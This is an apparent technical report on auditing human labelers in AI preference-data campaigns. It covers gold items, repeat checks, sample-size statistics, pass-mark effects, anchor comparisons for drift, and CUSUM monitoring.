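Suppose an auditor picked posts at random and used each group's majority answer as the key. A typical labeler under the detailed guidelines would match roughly 94% to 97% of the answers, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread over the posts. In the group that gave its own view, a typical labeler would match roughly 74% to 85%. On a 20-item test, that is about 19 right answers with guidelines and 15 to 17 without them, although nobody in the second group had been asked to agree with anyone else.

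In a rule-applying task, the gold answer is whatever the guidelines require. If the guidelines put truthfulness before style, a plain, correct response should beat a charming, false one, even for labelers who privately prefer the charming one. These gold items can be hard, and the campaign can still fairly hold labelers to them. However, Röttger and colleagues note that disagreement in a rule-applying task can mean either that labelers misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, so if many labelers miss the same item, the guidelines may be at fault. Before recording a failure, an auditor should be able to point to the rule that decides the item.

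When labelers give their own view, no rule can settle a disputed item, so a gold item can only test whether they are paying attention. It must be a comparison that people agree on whatever their values, and even very subjective tasks contain some. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in every country regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. The Community Alignment project applied the same principle by testing attention with prompts that had only one relevant response.

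Many preference campaigns ask which response is "better" or "more helpful" and offer a short definition, as the experiment did for its control group. People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own views, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. This was one experiment on hate speech, so the numbers may not carry over. But a company with brief instructions should probably assume its labelers are giving their own opinions, even if it meant them to apply a standard, and use only undisputed comparisons as gold items.

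### The mix of right answers

A set of gold items can have sound answers and still be a poor test if the answers follow a pattern. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), people judged whether texts were inappropriate in terms of values. Ten of every 50 texts were gold items, chosen because the preliminary judgments had all marked them as inappropriate. For each language, labelers had to agree on more than 95% of them. Since every gold answer was the same, someone who marked every text as inappropriate would have had a perfect score. (The project also had two people judge each text and brought in a third when they differed, which would have exposed such a labeler.)

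Patterns in the gold answers can influence honest labelers too. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had 255 people sort an online retailer's search results into four categories. About 83% of the ordinary results were "not matching". The labelers had to pass a training set of 20 gold items and then saw five more for every 20 ordinary results. Whenever they got a gold item wrong, they immediately saw the right answer and the reason for it. The researchers ran five versions of the task, in which the share of gold items with the answer "not matching" ranged from 8% to 84%.

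Individual labelers were most accurate when the gold items had nearly the same mix of answers as the real data. Their average accuracy rose from 69% in the version with the fewest "not matching" answers to 79% in the version with the most. But someone who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 83%, so some of the rise probably came from labelers learning to favor the common answer. When the researchers took the majority answer for each result, the version with about equal shares of "matching" and "not matching" gold did best, at 87.7% against 85% for the version that mirrored the real data. Le and colleagues explain that labelers notice when one answer dominates and then overlook the exceptions. Only 17 to 37 people passed the training in each version, so a gap of under three points is weak evidence, but balancing the answers takes little effort.

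Randomizing which response appears on the left, as *DARC* and *LLMAdBench* both did, keeps labelers from passing gold items by always clicking on the same side. They can still pass by always choosing the longer, more polite or more cautious response if that response wins in every gold item. For each such feature, the campaign needs some gold items in which the response that has it is the wrong choice.

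### Openly marked gold

The gold items in the search study did not stay secret for long, because labelers learned the right answer as soon as they made a mistake. The items therefore trained labelers instead of testing them. *Pearmut* has separate items for each purpose. Its tutorial items show a warning and stop labelers from continuing until they give an acceptable answer, while its attention checks record the result without telling them.

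Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested open feedback on a task with definite answers. Labelers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, drew a box around each face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. After submitting a gold item, they saw the correct boxes next to their own, their accuracy and any faces they had missed. The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered, and gave a missed face zero.

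The average score was 73.7 without gold items and 75.5 with one gold item for every four ordinary photographs. Showing all the gold items at the start gave about the same average, but quality then declined as people did more work, as it did without gold. Quality stayed steady when gold items continued throughout the job. Changing the pay to match the effort or splitting the photographs into smaller jobs did no better than the version without gold.

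An improved design reached 79.3. It showed many gold items early and fewer later, immediately gave another one to anyone who failed, and blocked people who failed three in a row and had a low average. A banner displayed each labeler's current accuracy and bonus level. Hettiachchi and colleagues added these features together, so the gain can't be credited to feedback alone. Part of the gain may also come from who stayed, since many people left after a few tasks in the versions with openly marked gold.

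The researchers assumed that every photograph had one correct answer, and they left out statues and cartoon faces to ensure this. In a preference campaign, openly marked gold items work best for teaching written rules. If the campaign wants people's own views, the feedback will teach labelers to imitate the answer key. Open gold items also can't serve as a hidden test, because a labeler who has seen the answer to an item can repeat it without judging the item.

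### Replacing old gold

Gold items become less effective as a campaign goes on. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) points out that small sets stop working as checks when they are reused, because labelers come to recognize the items. Labelers can also spot gold items they have never seen if the responses are old, as in OpenAI's 2019 project. An old response can be shorter or clumsier than current ones, and a labeler who notices this can tell which items to be careful with.

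The remedy is to keep making gold from the current model's responses, which is costly if people have to agree on every new item. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed automating this work. Their software altered items that people had already labeled to produce new gold items, and manual audits determined which alterations it should make. The survey reports that this raised the number of gold items per ordinary question without raising costs. A preference campaign could do something similar by planting errors in fresh responses and having a person check that each error makes the response worse.

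The c method can also draw on each new batch, but its estimates may become less reliable as the model changes. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on the original model's text must score very different text once training has changed that model. The reward model can then assign very different scores to a pair that people find close. People therefore need to check new candidates even if earlier ones were sound. They should also recheck old gold items whenever the guidelines change, because a new rule can make a right answer wrong.

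## How many audited items does it take to judge one labeler?

An auditor needs about 50 to 75 clear gold items, 65 repeat items or 550 spot checks of ordinary comparisons to distinguish a labeler who judges every comparison carefully from one who guesses on a fifth of them. These numbers allow a 10% chance of mistaking either labeler for the other. Ana's 20 gold items a week are plenty to catch someone who guesses on everything, but too few to detect smaller lapses reliably.

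A week's test gives an imprecise estimate. Ana's score of 15 out of 20 has an exact 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91%. Even if attentive labelers always match the key, her care rate could be anywhere from 2% to 83%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend reporting an exact interval with any score of this kind, and knew of no earlier work that had done so.

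### Checking ordinary work against an expert

The care-rate model from Liu and colleagues' *How Humans Help LLMs* also covers spot checks, where the reference is an expert with tastes of their own. Let p be the probability that an attentive labeler prefers response A, and p_e the probability that the expert does. If the labeler is attentive, the two agree when both choose A or both choose B, which has probability

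p·p_e + (1 − p)(1 − p_e) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

If the labeler flips a coin, they agree half the time. Combining the two cases gives

agreement rate = (1 + cη)/2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

The number c measures how much an item reveals about a labeler's care. It is 1 when everyone agrees on every answer and 0 when either the expert or the labelers are evenly split. It can be negative if the expert tends to prefer what most labelers reject.

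Suppose that on ordinary pairs, attentive labelers and the expert each choose the more popular response 85% of the time. Then c = 4 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.49. A fully attentive labeler (η = 1) will agree with the expert on 74.5% of pairs, and one who guesses on a fifth of them (η = 0.8) on 69.6%. The auditor has to detect a difference of five points. If a₁ and a₀ are the two expected agreement rates, the usual approximation for the number of items is

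n = 1.28² × (√(a₁(1 − a₁)) + √(a₀(1 − a₀)))² / (a₁ − a₀)²

where 1.28 is the number of standard errors that leaves a 10% chance of error on one side. The answer is about 550 items, with a pass mark near 72%. At Ana's pace of six minutes per comparison, a reviewer would need 55 hours to check one labeler.

The value of c in this example is realistic. Researchers in OpenAI's 2020 project agreed with each other 73% of the time, which corresponds to a c of 0.46 if they were all paying attention.

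Clearer items and a more reliable reference both reduce the number of audited items needed, as the table shows. In the second and fourth rows, the reference is always the more popular answer, as it might be if several experts had decided on the answer key together.

| What the auditor checks | c | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs (85%), one expert | 0.49 | 74.5% | 69.6% | 550 |
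| Ordinary pairs (85%), settled key | 0.70 | 85.0% | 78.0% | 200 |
| Clear pairs (97%), one expert | 0.88 | 94.2% | 85.3% | 73 |
| Clear pairs (97%), settled key | 0.94 | 97.0% | 87.6% | 47 |

The number of items needed depends just as much on how often the labeler guesses. With ordinary pairs and one expert, 24 items are enough to tell an attentive labeler from one who always guesses, but detecting someone who guesses on only a tenth of the pairs takes about 2,100. With clear gold items, seven are enough to identify a labeler who always guesses, if the auditor allows one miss.

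Auditing thousands of ordinary pairs would give a precise agreement rate, but it would not show whether a labeler's disagreements come from carelessness or mildly unusual taste. A labeler who agrees with the expert 69.6% of the time may be guessing on a fifth of the pairs. The same rate would result if the labeler judged every pair carefully but chose the popular response 78% of the time instead of 85%. Clear gold items leave less room for taste, which is a better reason to use them than the smaller sample they require.

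### Estimates from four real datasets

Liu and colleagues estimated how many items an auditor would need on real preference data. For any test based on n inspected labels, they proved that

(chance of passing a careless labeler) + (chance of failing a careful one) ≥ ½e^(−nD)

Here D measures how distinguishable the two labelers' labels are on average. If most pairs are close calls, D is small, because a careful labeler's choices look much like coin flips.

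Liu and colleagues calculated this limit for four datasets. In three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), reducing the combined error to a reasonable level takes about 100 to 500 inspected labels. The fourth, the curated Skywork dataset, needs far fewer because one response is clearly better in most of its pairs. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week and the company wants to judge them every week, experts would have to inspect a few hundred of those labels. Liu and colleagues remark that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts as labelers instead, but would then have to assess the experts.

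The range of 100 to 500 items is optimistic, since the limit holds even for an auditor who knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response. The limit is also loose. For pairs on which 85% of people agree, the formula shows that at least 53 items are needed to reach a combined error of 20%, but the best test needs about 200. The preference probabilities are also estimates. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, they came from reward models that the researchers first corrected for overconfidence, and for the other two datasets, they came from existing ratings by people or GPT-4. The order of magnitude is therefore more reliable than the exact range.

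### Asking the same labeler twice

Repeat items avoid the problem of the expert's taste. Liu and colleagues assume that if a labeler guessed the first time, the two answers match half the time. If the labeler was careful, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ represents honest inconsistency. A δ of 0.1 means that a careful labeler contradicts their earlier answer on 5% of repeats. Overall,

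self-agreement rate = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

This is the expert formula with 1 − δ in place of c, so repeats are more informative than spot checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. With δ = 0.1, a fully attentive labeler repeats 95% of their answers and one with η = 0.8 repeats 86%. Telling the two apart takes about 65 extra labels, or six and a half hours at Ana's pace, and none of an expert's time.

The result depends heavily on δ. In the study with 80 hidden repeats described earlier, the steadier of the two people kept the same label 84% of the time. Their task was not a preference comparison, but if careful labelers were normally that consistent on pairs, δ would be 0.32 and the auditor would need about 220 repeats. Auditors should therefore measure δ on labelers they know to be careful before setting a pass mark. δ also depends on the items, because people contradict themselves more on close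 calls.

The formula also applies carelessness only to the first answer, but attention could lapse independently each time a labeler answers. The self-agreement rate would then be ½ + η²(1 − δ)/2, and a labeler with η = 0.8 would repeat only 79% of their answers. About 25 repeats would be enough. The real number may lie anywhere between these cases, and Liu and colleagues can't determine it because they simulated the repeats instead of collecting them from labelers.

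A labeler who consistently applies a wrong rule can outscore a careful labeler on this test. For example, someone who always picks the longer response will match all their earlier answers, which a careful labeler will not. Swapping the responses' sides will expose someone who always clicks on the left, because all their answers will change, but it won't expose a preference for length. A labeler who remembers the first answer can also copy it without rereading the responses. Repeats therefore work best alongside gold items on which such a rule gives the wrong answer.

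### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

It is also possible to estimate care from ordinary labels alone. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, designed a method for chatbot users, whom a company can't easily test with gold or repeats. One response in each pair comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive people should choose the stronger model's response more often, while guessers will choose each equally. If attentive people prefer the stronger model in a share μ of pairs, then

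share of choices for the stronger model = ½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.7, telling η = 1 from η = 0.8 takes about 890 labels. That is more than two weeks of Ana's work, but they are all ordinary labels that she would have produced for the campaign anyway.

Care and strength of preference have the same effect on the total. As Cai and Li point out, a 60% share for the stronger model can mean that μ is 0.6 and the person is fully attentive, or that μ is 1 and the person is attentive a fifth of the time. The company therefore has to know μ. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of pairs judged by engineers or language experts, but with 50 pairs and a true μ of 0.6, the estimate would have a standard error of seven percentage points, which is far too imprecise for judging individuals. They also use the same μ for everyone in their main analysis, so someone who honestly likes the weaker model's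 style will look careless.

### Stopping a spot check early

To decide whether to accept a batch, an auditor only needs to know whether its error rate is above or below a limit, not the precise rate. Klie and colleagues use acceptance sampling for this, a method the US military originally used to check equipment on delivery. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate, a higher unacceptable one, and how often to tolerate a wrong decision at each. In Klie and colleagues' comparisons, this method required inspecting up to 50% fewer items than estimating the error rate with equivalent guarantees.

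Suppose a reviewer wants to accept batches with 5% wrong labels and reject batches with 15%, again with at most a 10% chance of error each way. The reviewer can inspect 60 labels and reject the batch if more than five are wrong. Alternatively, the reviewer can inspect 32 labels first, then accept the batch if at most one is wrong or reject it if more than five are. If two to five are wrong, the reviewer inspects another 32 and rejects the batch if the total number wrong exceeds five. This two-stage plan meets the same error limits but averages only 47 inspections on a batch with 5% wrong labels.

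The audited labels must be a random sample. If a reviewer or software picks the ones that look suspicious, the sample may have a higher error rate than the batch. Each label must also be either right or wrong, so the method suits factual errors and violations of written rules. If a reviewer counts every difference of taste as an error, even careful work on ordinary pairs will fail. At the 74.5% agreement in the earlier example, about a quarter of a perfectly attentive labeler's answers would count as wrong.

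### Sixteen out of twenty, every week

A test that is reasonably fair once can become unfair when a campaign repeats it every week. Ana's campaign requires at least 16 right answers on 20 gold items. Suppose a good labeler gets 90% of gold items right in the long run. That rate is plausible, since *Play Favorites (2025)*, a study of bias in AI judges, found that trained labelers agreed with colleagues who had more expertise 91% of the time on average, on a random set of 210 items. The table shows how often labelers of different accuracy would fail, assuming that their accuracy stays constant and each item is independent.

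| Long-run accuracy on gold | Fails in a given week | Fails at least once in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 68% |
| 85% | 17% | 99% |
| 80% | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 75% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

Over half a year, two thirds of the labelers who are right 90% of the time will fail at least one weekly test by chance. If a single failure means dismissal, the campaign will lose most of its good labelers. A labeler who is right 75% of the time still passes 41% of the tests.

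The share of failures that are false flags also depends on how many labelers are poor. If 90 labelers in a group of 100 are 90% accurate and the other ten are 75% accurate, about four good labelers and six poor ones will fail in a typical week, so about four in ten failures will be false flags.

Using clear gold items doesn't fix the rule. If attentive people get them right 97% of the time, a labeler who guesses on a fifth of all items will be right 87.6% of the time and pass about nine weeks in ten. The pass mark is too low to catch this labeler, but raising it to 18 would fail many more of the good labelers who are right 90% of the time.

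Testing labelers on four weeks of gold items at a time reduces false flags. With the same 80% pass mark, a labeler needs 64 right answers out of 80. Someone who is right 90% of the time fails this test only 0.2% of the time, and their chance of at least one false flag over 24 weeks falls from 65% to about 1%. A labeler at 75% accuracy fails each four-week test about 82% of the time, but flagging that person takes almost five weeks on average, compared with less than two under the weekly rule. Campaign staff could hold back doubtful labels in the meantime so that they don't reach the reward model.

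Another option is to require two weekly failures in a row, which flags the 75% labeler after an average of 4.6 weeks and gives the 90% labeler about a 4% chance of a false flag in 26 weeks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a similarly patient approach, in which the response to problems was mostly extra guidance.

By contrast, *PlaylistEval* voids all of a labeler's ratings after one failed check. That did no harm there because nobody failed, but in a long campaign it would throw out good labelers' work. A labeler who gets 99% of trivial checks right has an 18% chance of failing at least one of 20, and is almost certain to fail at least one of the 520 that Ana would see in half a year.

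All these examples treat labelers as good or poor, but there may be no such division. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistent people's judgments were in the PluriHarms dataset by comparing the variation in each person's answers on a theme with what random answers would produce. Most people were more consistent than chance, but the scores formed a continuous spread instead of two groups. If care rates are spread out in the same way, many labelers will be close to any pass mark, and whether they pass will depend on luck.

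### When labelers aim for the pass mark

So far, we have treated the labeler's care rate as fixed. If that rate is clearly above or below the pass mark, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of audited items grows. If 100 items leave a 10% chance of error, 200 might leave about 1% and 300 about 0.1%.

But labelers may adjust their effort to the test. Suppose Ana earns a bonus for passing, and knows the pass mark and roughly how many gold items she gets. On a short test, she has to work well above the required standard to be safe from bad luck, but luck matters less on a longer test, so she can ease off and still be fairly sure of her bonus. The more items the company adds, the closer she can work to the pass mark, where labelers are hardest to judge.

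Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions proves how much this slows the auditor down. They assume that labelers dislike risk and can choose any level of effort, and that each further improvement takes at least as much effort as the last. The company sets the pass mark and the bonus so that labelers will choose the effort it wants. Under these conditions, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to

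1/√(n log n)

instead of exponentially. Going from 100 gold items to 10,000 would cut the variance only about 14-fold. Even at the desired level of effort, a labeler would therefore keep a noticeable risk of failing, for which the company has to compensate with higher pay.

The slow rate depends on labelers being able to adjust their effort in small steps. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues contrast it with an earlier model in which people choose among a few distinct levels of effort and longer tests bring exponential gains. Real labelers are probably somewhere in between. Few can tell whether they are attentive 94% or 96% of the time, but they can learn from experience that they always pass comfortably. Neither paper reports an experiment on whether labelers relax as tests get longer. Pay that rises gradually with the score gives a labeler less reason to stop at the pass mark,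 and in the model it closes the gap faster, at a rate of 1/n.

### How much gold, and when

Every gold item takes the place of a comparison the campaign could have used. Gold typically makes up a fixed 10 to 30% of each worker's tasks on crowdsourcing sites, according to *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016). Three research projects surveyed in that paper used the same kind of task but had 13%, 20% and 30% gold, with pass marks of 67%, 80% and 85%. None explained how it chose its numbers. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens to about a hundred gold items.

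A simple formula comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. They studied people who estimate numbers, such as prices, and who may consistently guess too high or too low. Gold items reveal this bias so that the company can subtract it before averaging everyone's estimates. If each person answers ℓ items, of which k are gold, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

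(1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k)

Adding gold items lets the company correct each person's bias more accurately but leaves fewer useful answers. The best number of gold items per person, k, is close to the square root of the number of comparisons that person labels, ℓ. For Ana's 400 comparisons a week, that is about 20, which is how many she gets. If the company also has to learn how erratic each person is, the best number rises to about 32.

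The researchers tested the rule on 155 students' estimates of the prices of household items and 386 people's forecasts of American football scores. The number of gold items it recommended was close to the best number for football and somewhat too low for prices, though the shortfall reduced accuracy only slightly.

For half a year of Ana's work, or 10,400 comparisons, the same rule gives about 102 gold items, or four a week. This assumes that the way she labels doesn't change during that time. Getting a fresh estimate every week means applying the rule to each week separately, which brings the number back to 20 a week.

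The company needs even less gold if it also scores people by their agreement with others on ordinary items. The best number of gold items per person is then about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of different ordinary items. If Ana and her colleagues shared a pool of 10,000 ordinary items, she would need only four gold items among her 400. But this depends on modeling people's errors correctly. When the researchers deliberately used a model that ignored bias, the best share of gold rose to almost half of all the work. In a preference campaign, a model that treats minority tastes as errors could fail in a similar way.

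The square-root rule is also meant to minimize the error in averages of many people's answers, not to judge one labeler. Preference campaigns often collect only one label per comparison, so they have nothing to average. Twenty gold items may be the best number for correcting price estimates but too few to decide whether Ana should keep her job.

Bragg and colleagues vary how many gold items each labeler gets. Their software continually estimates whether each labeler is skilled and whether they are still making an effort. After each answer, it decides whether to give the labeler a gold item or an ordinary one, or to replace the labeler. It gains one point for each correct answer to an ordinary item and loses points for each wrong one. The penalty depends on the accuracy the company wants. If the company wants at least 75%, the penalty is three points, so only labelers who are more than 75%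 accurate are worth keeping.

In simulations, the software learned to test newcomers several times and then make about one item in six a gold item. After a wrong answer, it tested the labeler again. The simulated labelers had a 1% chance after each item of giving up and answering at random from then on, so they lasted about 100 items on average. Professional labelers like Ana presumably last much longer and need less frequent testing. When the researchers set the chance of giving up to zero, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start.

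They also replayed three sets of real answers from Mechanical Turk, in which people had matched names in sentences to Wikipedia articles. They compared the adaptive method mainly with a fixed test of seven gold items at the start, which dismissed anyone who made more than one mistake. Such a test would dismiss 15% of labelers who are right 90% of the time. In one dataset, the adaptive method scored 111% more points than the fixed test, and the answers it collected were 90.8% accurate, compared with 87.5% for the fixed test and 79.8% with no testing. In another dataset, it scored 35% more points. In the third, every method lost points because few labelers were good enough for the 85% accuracy the researchers wanted.

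The gain was largest where some inaccurate labelers had answered many questions. In the other two datasets, most of the least accurate labelers quit on their own after a few items, so there was less to gain from dismissing them. Bragg and colleagues note that their approach needs questions with objective answers, so a preference campaign can use it only with gold items that have a clear correct answer.

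The real datasets did not record the order in which people answered, so the researchers shuffled the answers and assumed that nobody's accuracy changed. So only the simulations tested whether adaptive gold can catch people who start well and get worse. In the face-labeling experiment with openly marked gold, which used real labelers, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that combining early and regular tests kept quality up better than either alone. But their gold items also gave feedback, so the benefit may have come from teaching people rather than identifying those who had stopped trying.

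## How can an audit tell that a labeler's judgment has changed?

An auditor has to compare a labeler's answers to the same material at different times to tell whether the labeler's judgment has changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to deal with labels that change over time. For preferences, the most useful calibration tasks are gold items for individual labelers and anchor comparisons for the whole group. A running tally of the results can reveal a large change within days and a moderate one within a week or two.

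### Four reasons for falling agreement

Suppose a reviewer agrees with 77% of Ana's ordinary choices in March and only 67% in May. Ana's judgment may have changed, or the whole group's may have changed with hers. The model may have improved so much that most pairs are now close calls. Or the company may have changed its guidelines or gold answers, so some choices that were right in March are wrong in May.

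Harder pairs could account for an entire drop in agreement between labelers. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which set a summary from an early model against one written by a person. They agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model. If a campaign moves from easy pairs to hard ones as its model improves, agreement could fall by 15 points without anyone judging worse.

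The table shows how an auditor can separate the four causes. It assumes that the gold items are new each month but equally difficult.

| What changed | Gold items | Anchor comparisons | Agreement in the shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Only Ana's score falls | The group's answers barely move | Ana agrees less with the others, who agree with each other as before |
| The whole group | Many scores may fall | The group's answers move | May fall, rise or stay the same |
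| The responses | Scores stay level | The group's answers stay level | Falls for everyone |
| The guidelines or gold answers | Many labelers start missing the same items on the same date | The group's answers may move as labelers adopt the new rule | May dip while some labelers still follow the old rule |

The auditor can test whether a new answer key caused the drop in Ana's scores by grading her March answers with the May key. If those answers also score worse, the drop came from the new key rather than a change in Ana's judgment.

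An auditor can detect a change in one labeler's taste by repeating items months later, but has to allow for ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They could also rate two responses as about the same, which probably lowered the figure. If a labeler repeats 68% of her March choices in May, that alone is not evidence of drift.

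The direction of a labeler's changes is more informative than their number. Suppose she judges 100 old comparisons again and reverses 32 of her choices. If she is just inconsistent, she should switch to the longer response about as often as to the shorter one. If 24 of the 32 switches go to the longer response, she has probably come to value length more, since chance produces such a lopsided split less than 1% of the time.

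### Anchor comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues worried that labelers' criteria would gradually shift as new people joined and experienced ones did more of the work. They put anchor comparisons in most batches, each pairing a summary from their supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human summaries, with one written by the post's author. They tracked how often labelers preferred one source to the other and found that the share stayed "relatively constant, within noise".

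This check can rule out smaller drifts when it uses more anchor comparisons. If the share is near 50% and each of two batches has 100 anchors, the difference between the batches has a standard error of about seven points, so a ten-point shift could be due to chance. With 1,000 anchors in each batch, the standard error is about two points and the same shift would be obvious. The researchers' description of the check doesn't give these figures. They also trained several versions of the baseline during the project, and a change of version could move the share even if labelers' judgment didn't change.

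Anchors add little to a campaign's cost because nobody has to establish a right answer for them and their labels can still be used for training. The training data for the 2020 project included 5,404 comparisons of human summaries with the first baseline and 12,779 with the second.

When the share moves, the auditor should check who was labeling. Suppose 100 experienced labelers prefer the human text 70% of the time. By May, 40 of them have left, and their replacements prefer it only 50% of the time. The group's share drops to 62% although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the people who worked in both months avoids mistaking turnover for a change in judgment.

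Labelers' tastes can also change while the share stays steady. Two labelers who shift in opposite directions can cancel each other out. If the human and model summaries are equally formal, a growing taste for formal writing won't affect the share. Detecting changes in several such tastes requires several kinds of anchor.

### Scores drift more easily than choices

Ziegler and colleagues explain that their early 1-to-10 scores drifted because labelers adjusted to the changing model. If most responses are better than they were a month ago, a response that would have gotten an 8 then may now seem ordinary and get a 6.

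Choosing between two responses removes this particular problem. Suppose a labeler's score is the quality of the response, q, minus the labeler's current strictness, t. The difference between two scores given at the same time is

(q(A) − t) − (q(B) − t) = q(A) − q(B)

so strictness cancels out. A labeler who has become harder to please will be harsher on both responses and still choose the same one. However, a labeler who has started to care more about length and less about accuracy will choose differently, and anchors are meant to catch that kind of drift.

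This may be why Ziegler and colleagues saw drift and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) did not, but neither team tested this explanation. Stiennon's team also trained its labelers more thoroughly and gave them regular feedback, either of which could have kept their standards steady.

### Why labelers can all shift without disagreeing

If two labelers each choose the longer response with probability p, they agree with probability

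p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose two labelers each independently choose the longer response with probability p. At p = 0.3, they agree 58% of the time. If the whole group comes to prefer longer responses and p rises to 0.7, agreement dips to 50% along the way, which an auditor could easily blame on harder pairs, and then returns to 58%, even though the group's preference has reversed. If p then climbs to 0.8, agreement rises to 68%, and an auditor could mistake the growing bias for better work. An auditor can detect the change only by comparing the labels with something outside the group's current answers.

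*Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* (Jung and Lease, 2015) makes the same point about majority answers, which also give no protection against labelers who collude. Expert answers help only if the experts' judgment hasn't shifted too. A researcher who reads the same polished responses as the labelers every week may come to share their new taste, so it is worth having researchers judge some of their old comparisons again.

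Working conditions could also shift a whole group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material might change what labelers reward, and that people working under the same conditions might change in the same direction. Suppose labelers normally prefer response A 60% of the time, but only 40% of the time when they are under strain, and that 30% of the labels come from strained labelers. The average is then

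0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

Collecting more labels under the same conditions brings the estimate closer to 54%, not 60%. The effect would average out only if strain pushed people in different directions. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data showing that labelers shift in this way. They also note that preference datasets usually don't record breaks, workload or what a labeler had seen before, which would make such a shift hard to trace afterwards.

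### A running chart of one labeler's score

For individual labelers, auditors can borrow methods from other kinds of quality control. Exam boards, for example, mix "seeded" scripts, which senior examiners have already marked, into an examiner's work. If the examiner's marks on these scripts start to differ from the agreed marks, the examiner's judgment has probably changed.

The simplest tool is a running chart of the labeler's gold score, week by week, with a line at the usual level and a limit below it. Ana normally gets 90% of her gold items right. With 20 items a week, the standard error of her weekly score is

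√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 6.7 percentage points

Control charts in factories traditionally set the limit three standard errors below the usual level. For Ana, that is just under 70%, so a score of 13 or lower sets off an alarm. False alarms are very rare, but if her accuracy drops to 75%, she will fall below the limit in only about one week in five, and the average wait for an alarm is nearly five weeks. The rule of 16 out of 20 sets the limit only one and a half standard errors down, so it detects a drop sooner but gives more false alarms.

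A labeler's average accuracy since the start of the campaign is a poor way to detect a recent change in judgment. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that this average moves less and less as answers accumulate. If a labeler had 468 right answers out of 520 after half a year, a bad week of 15 out of 20 would lower the average only from 90% to 89.4%.

### Adding up the misses

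A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids both the long average and the fixed week. The auditor updates a running total S after every gold item:

S = max(0, S + z)

The value of z depends on how much more likely the result is from a labeler who has changed than from one who has not. To detect a drop from 90% to 75%, the auditor uses

miss: z = ln(0.25 / 0.10) = +0.916

hit: z = ln(0.75 / 0.90) = −0.182

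A miss therefore adds about as much to S as five hits subtract. S never falls below zero, so months of good work can't hide a later decline. When S reaches a threshold, here 3, the auditor looks into the labeler's work.

Suppose Ana gets all 12 gold items right from Monday to Wednesday, so S is zero on Thursday morning. These are her next 12 items, four a day:

| Day | Results | S after each item |
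|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Hit, miss, hit, hit | 0, 0.92, 0.73, 0.55 |
| Friday | Hit, miss, miss, hit | 0.37, 1.29, 2.20, 2.02 |
| Monday | Hit, miss, hit, miss | 1.84, 2.75, 2.57, 3.49 |

The alarm goes off on Monday evening. Under the weekly rule, Ana would have passed the first week with 17 out of 20, and her errors from that week would not have counted in the next.

The usual approximations for the average wait, counted in gold items, are

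after the drop: (h − 1 + e^−h) / 0.092

between false alarms: (e^h − h − 1) / 0.072

where h is the threshold, 0.092 is the average rise in S per item at 75% accuracy, and 0.072 is its average fall at 90%. With h = 3, the alarm comes about 22 gold items after the drop, or some 440 comparisons if 5% of the work is gold. A labeler who hasn't changed sets off a false alarm about every 220 gold items. Both formulas assume that S stops exactly at 3, but it usually jumps past, as it did on Monday. Allowing for this overshoot, the waits are about 27 and 376 gold items. For Ana, that is a week and a half after a real drop and 19 weeks between false alarms.

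Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 means that an alarm comes about 43 items after a drop instead of 22, but false alarms come nearly 2,000 items apart instead of 220. A large campaign will probably want the higher threshold, because with 100 labelers like Ana, a threshold of 3 would produce about five false alarms a week.

### When CUSUM beats a weekly rule

A CUSUM threshold of 3.2 makes the comparison fair because false alarms are then equally rare under each method. The table shows the average number of gold items until an alarm if the labeler's accuracy changes on a Monday morning and S starts at zero.

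| Accuracy from Monday on | 16 out of 20 each week | CUSUM with threshold 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 463 | 460 |
| 85% | 118 | 108 |
| 75% | 34 | 29 |
| 50% | 20 | 9 |

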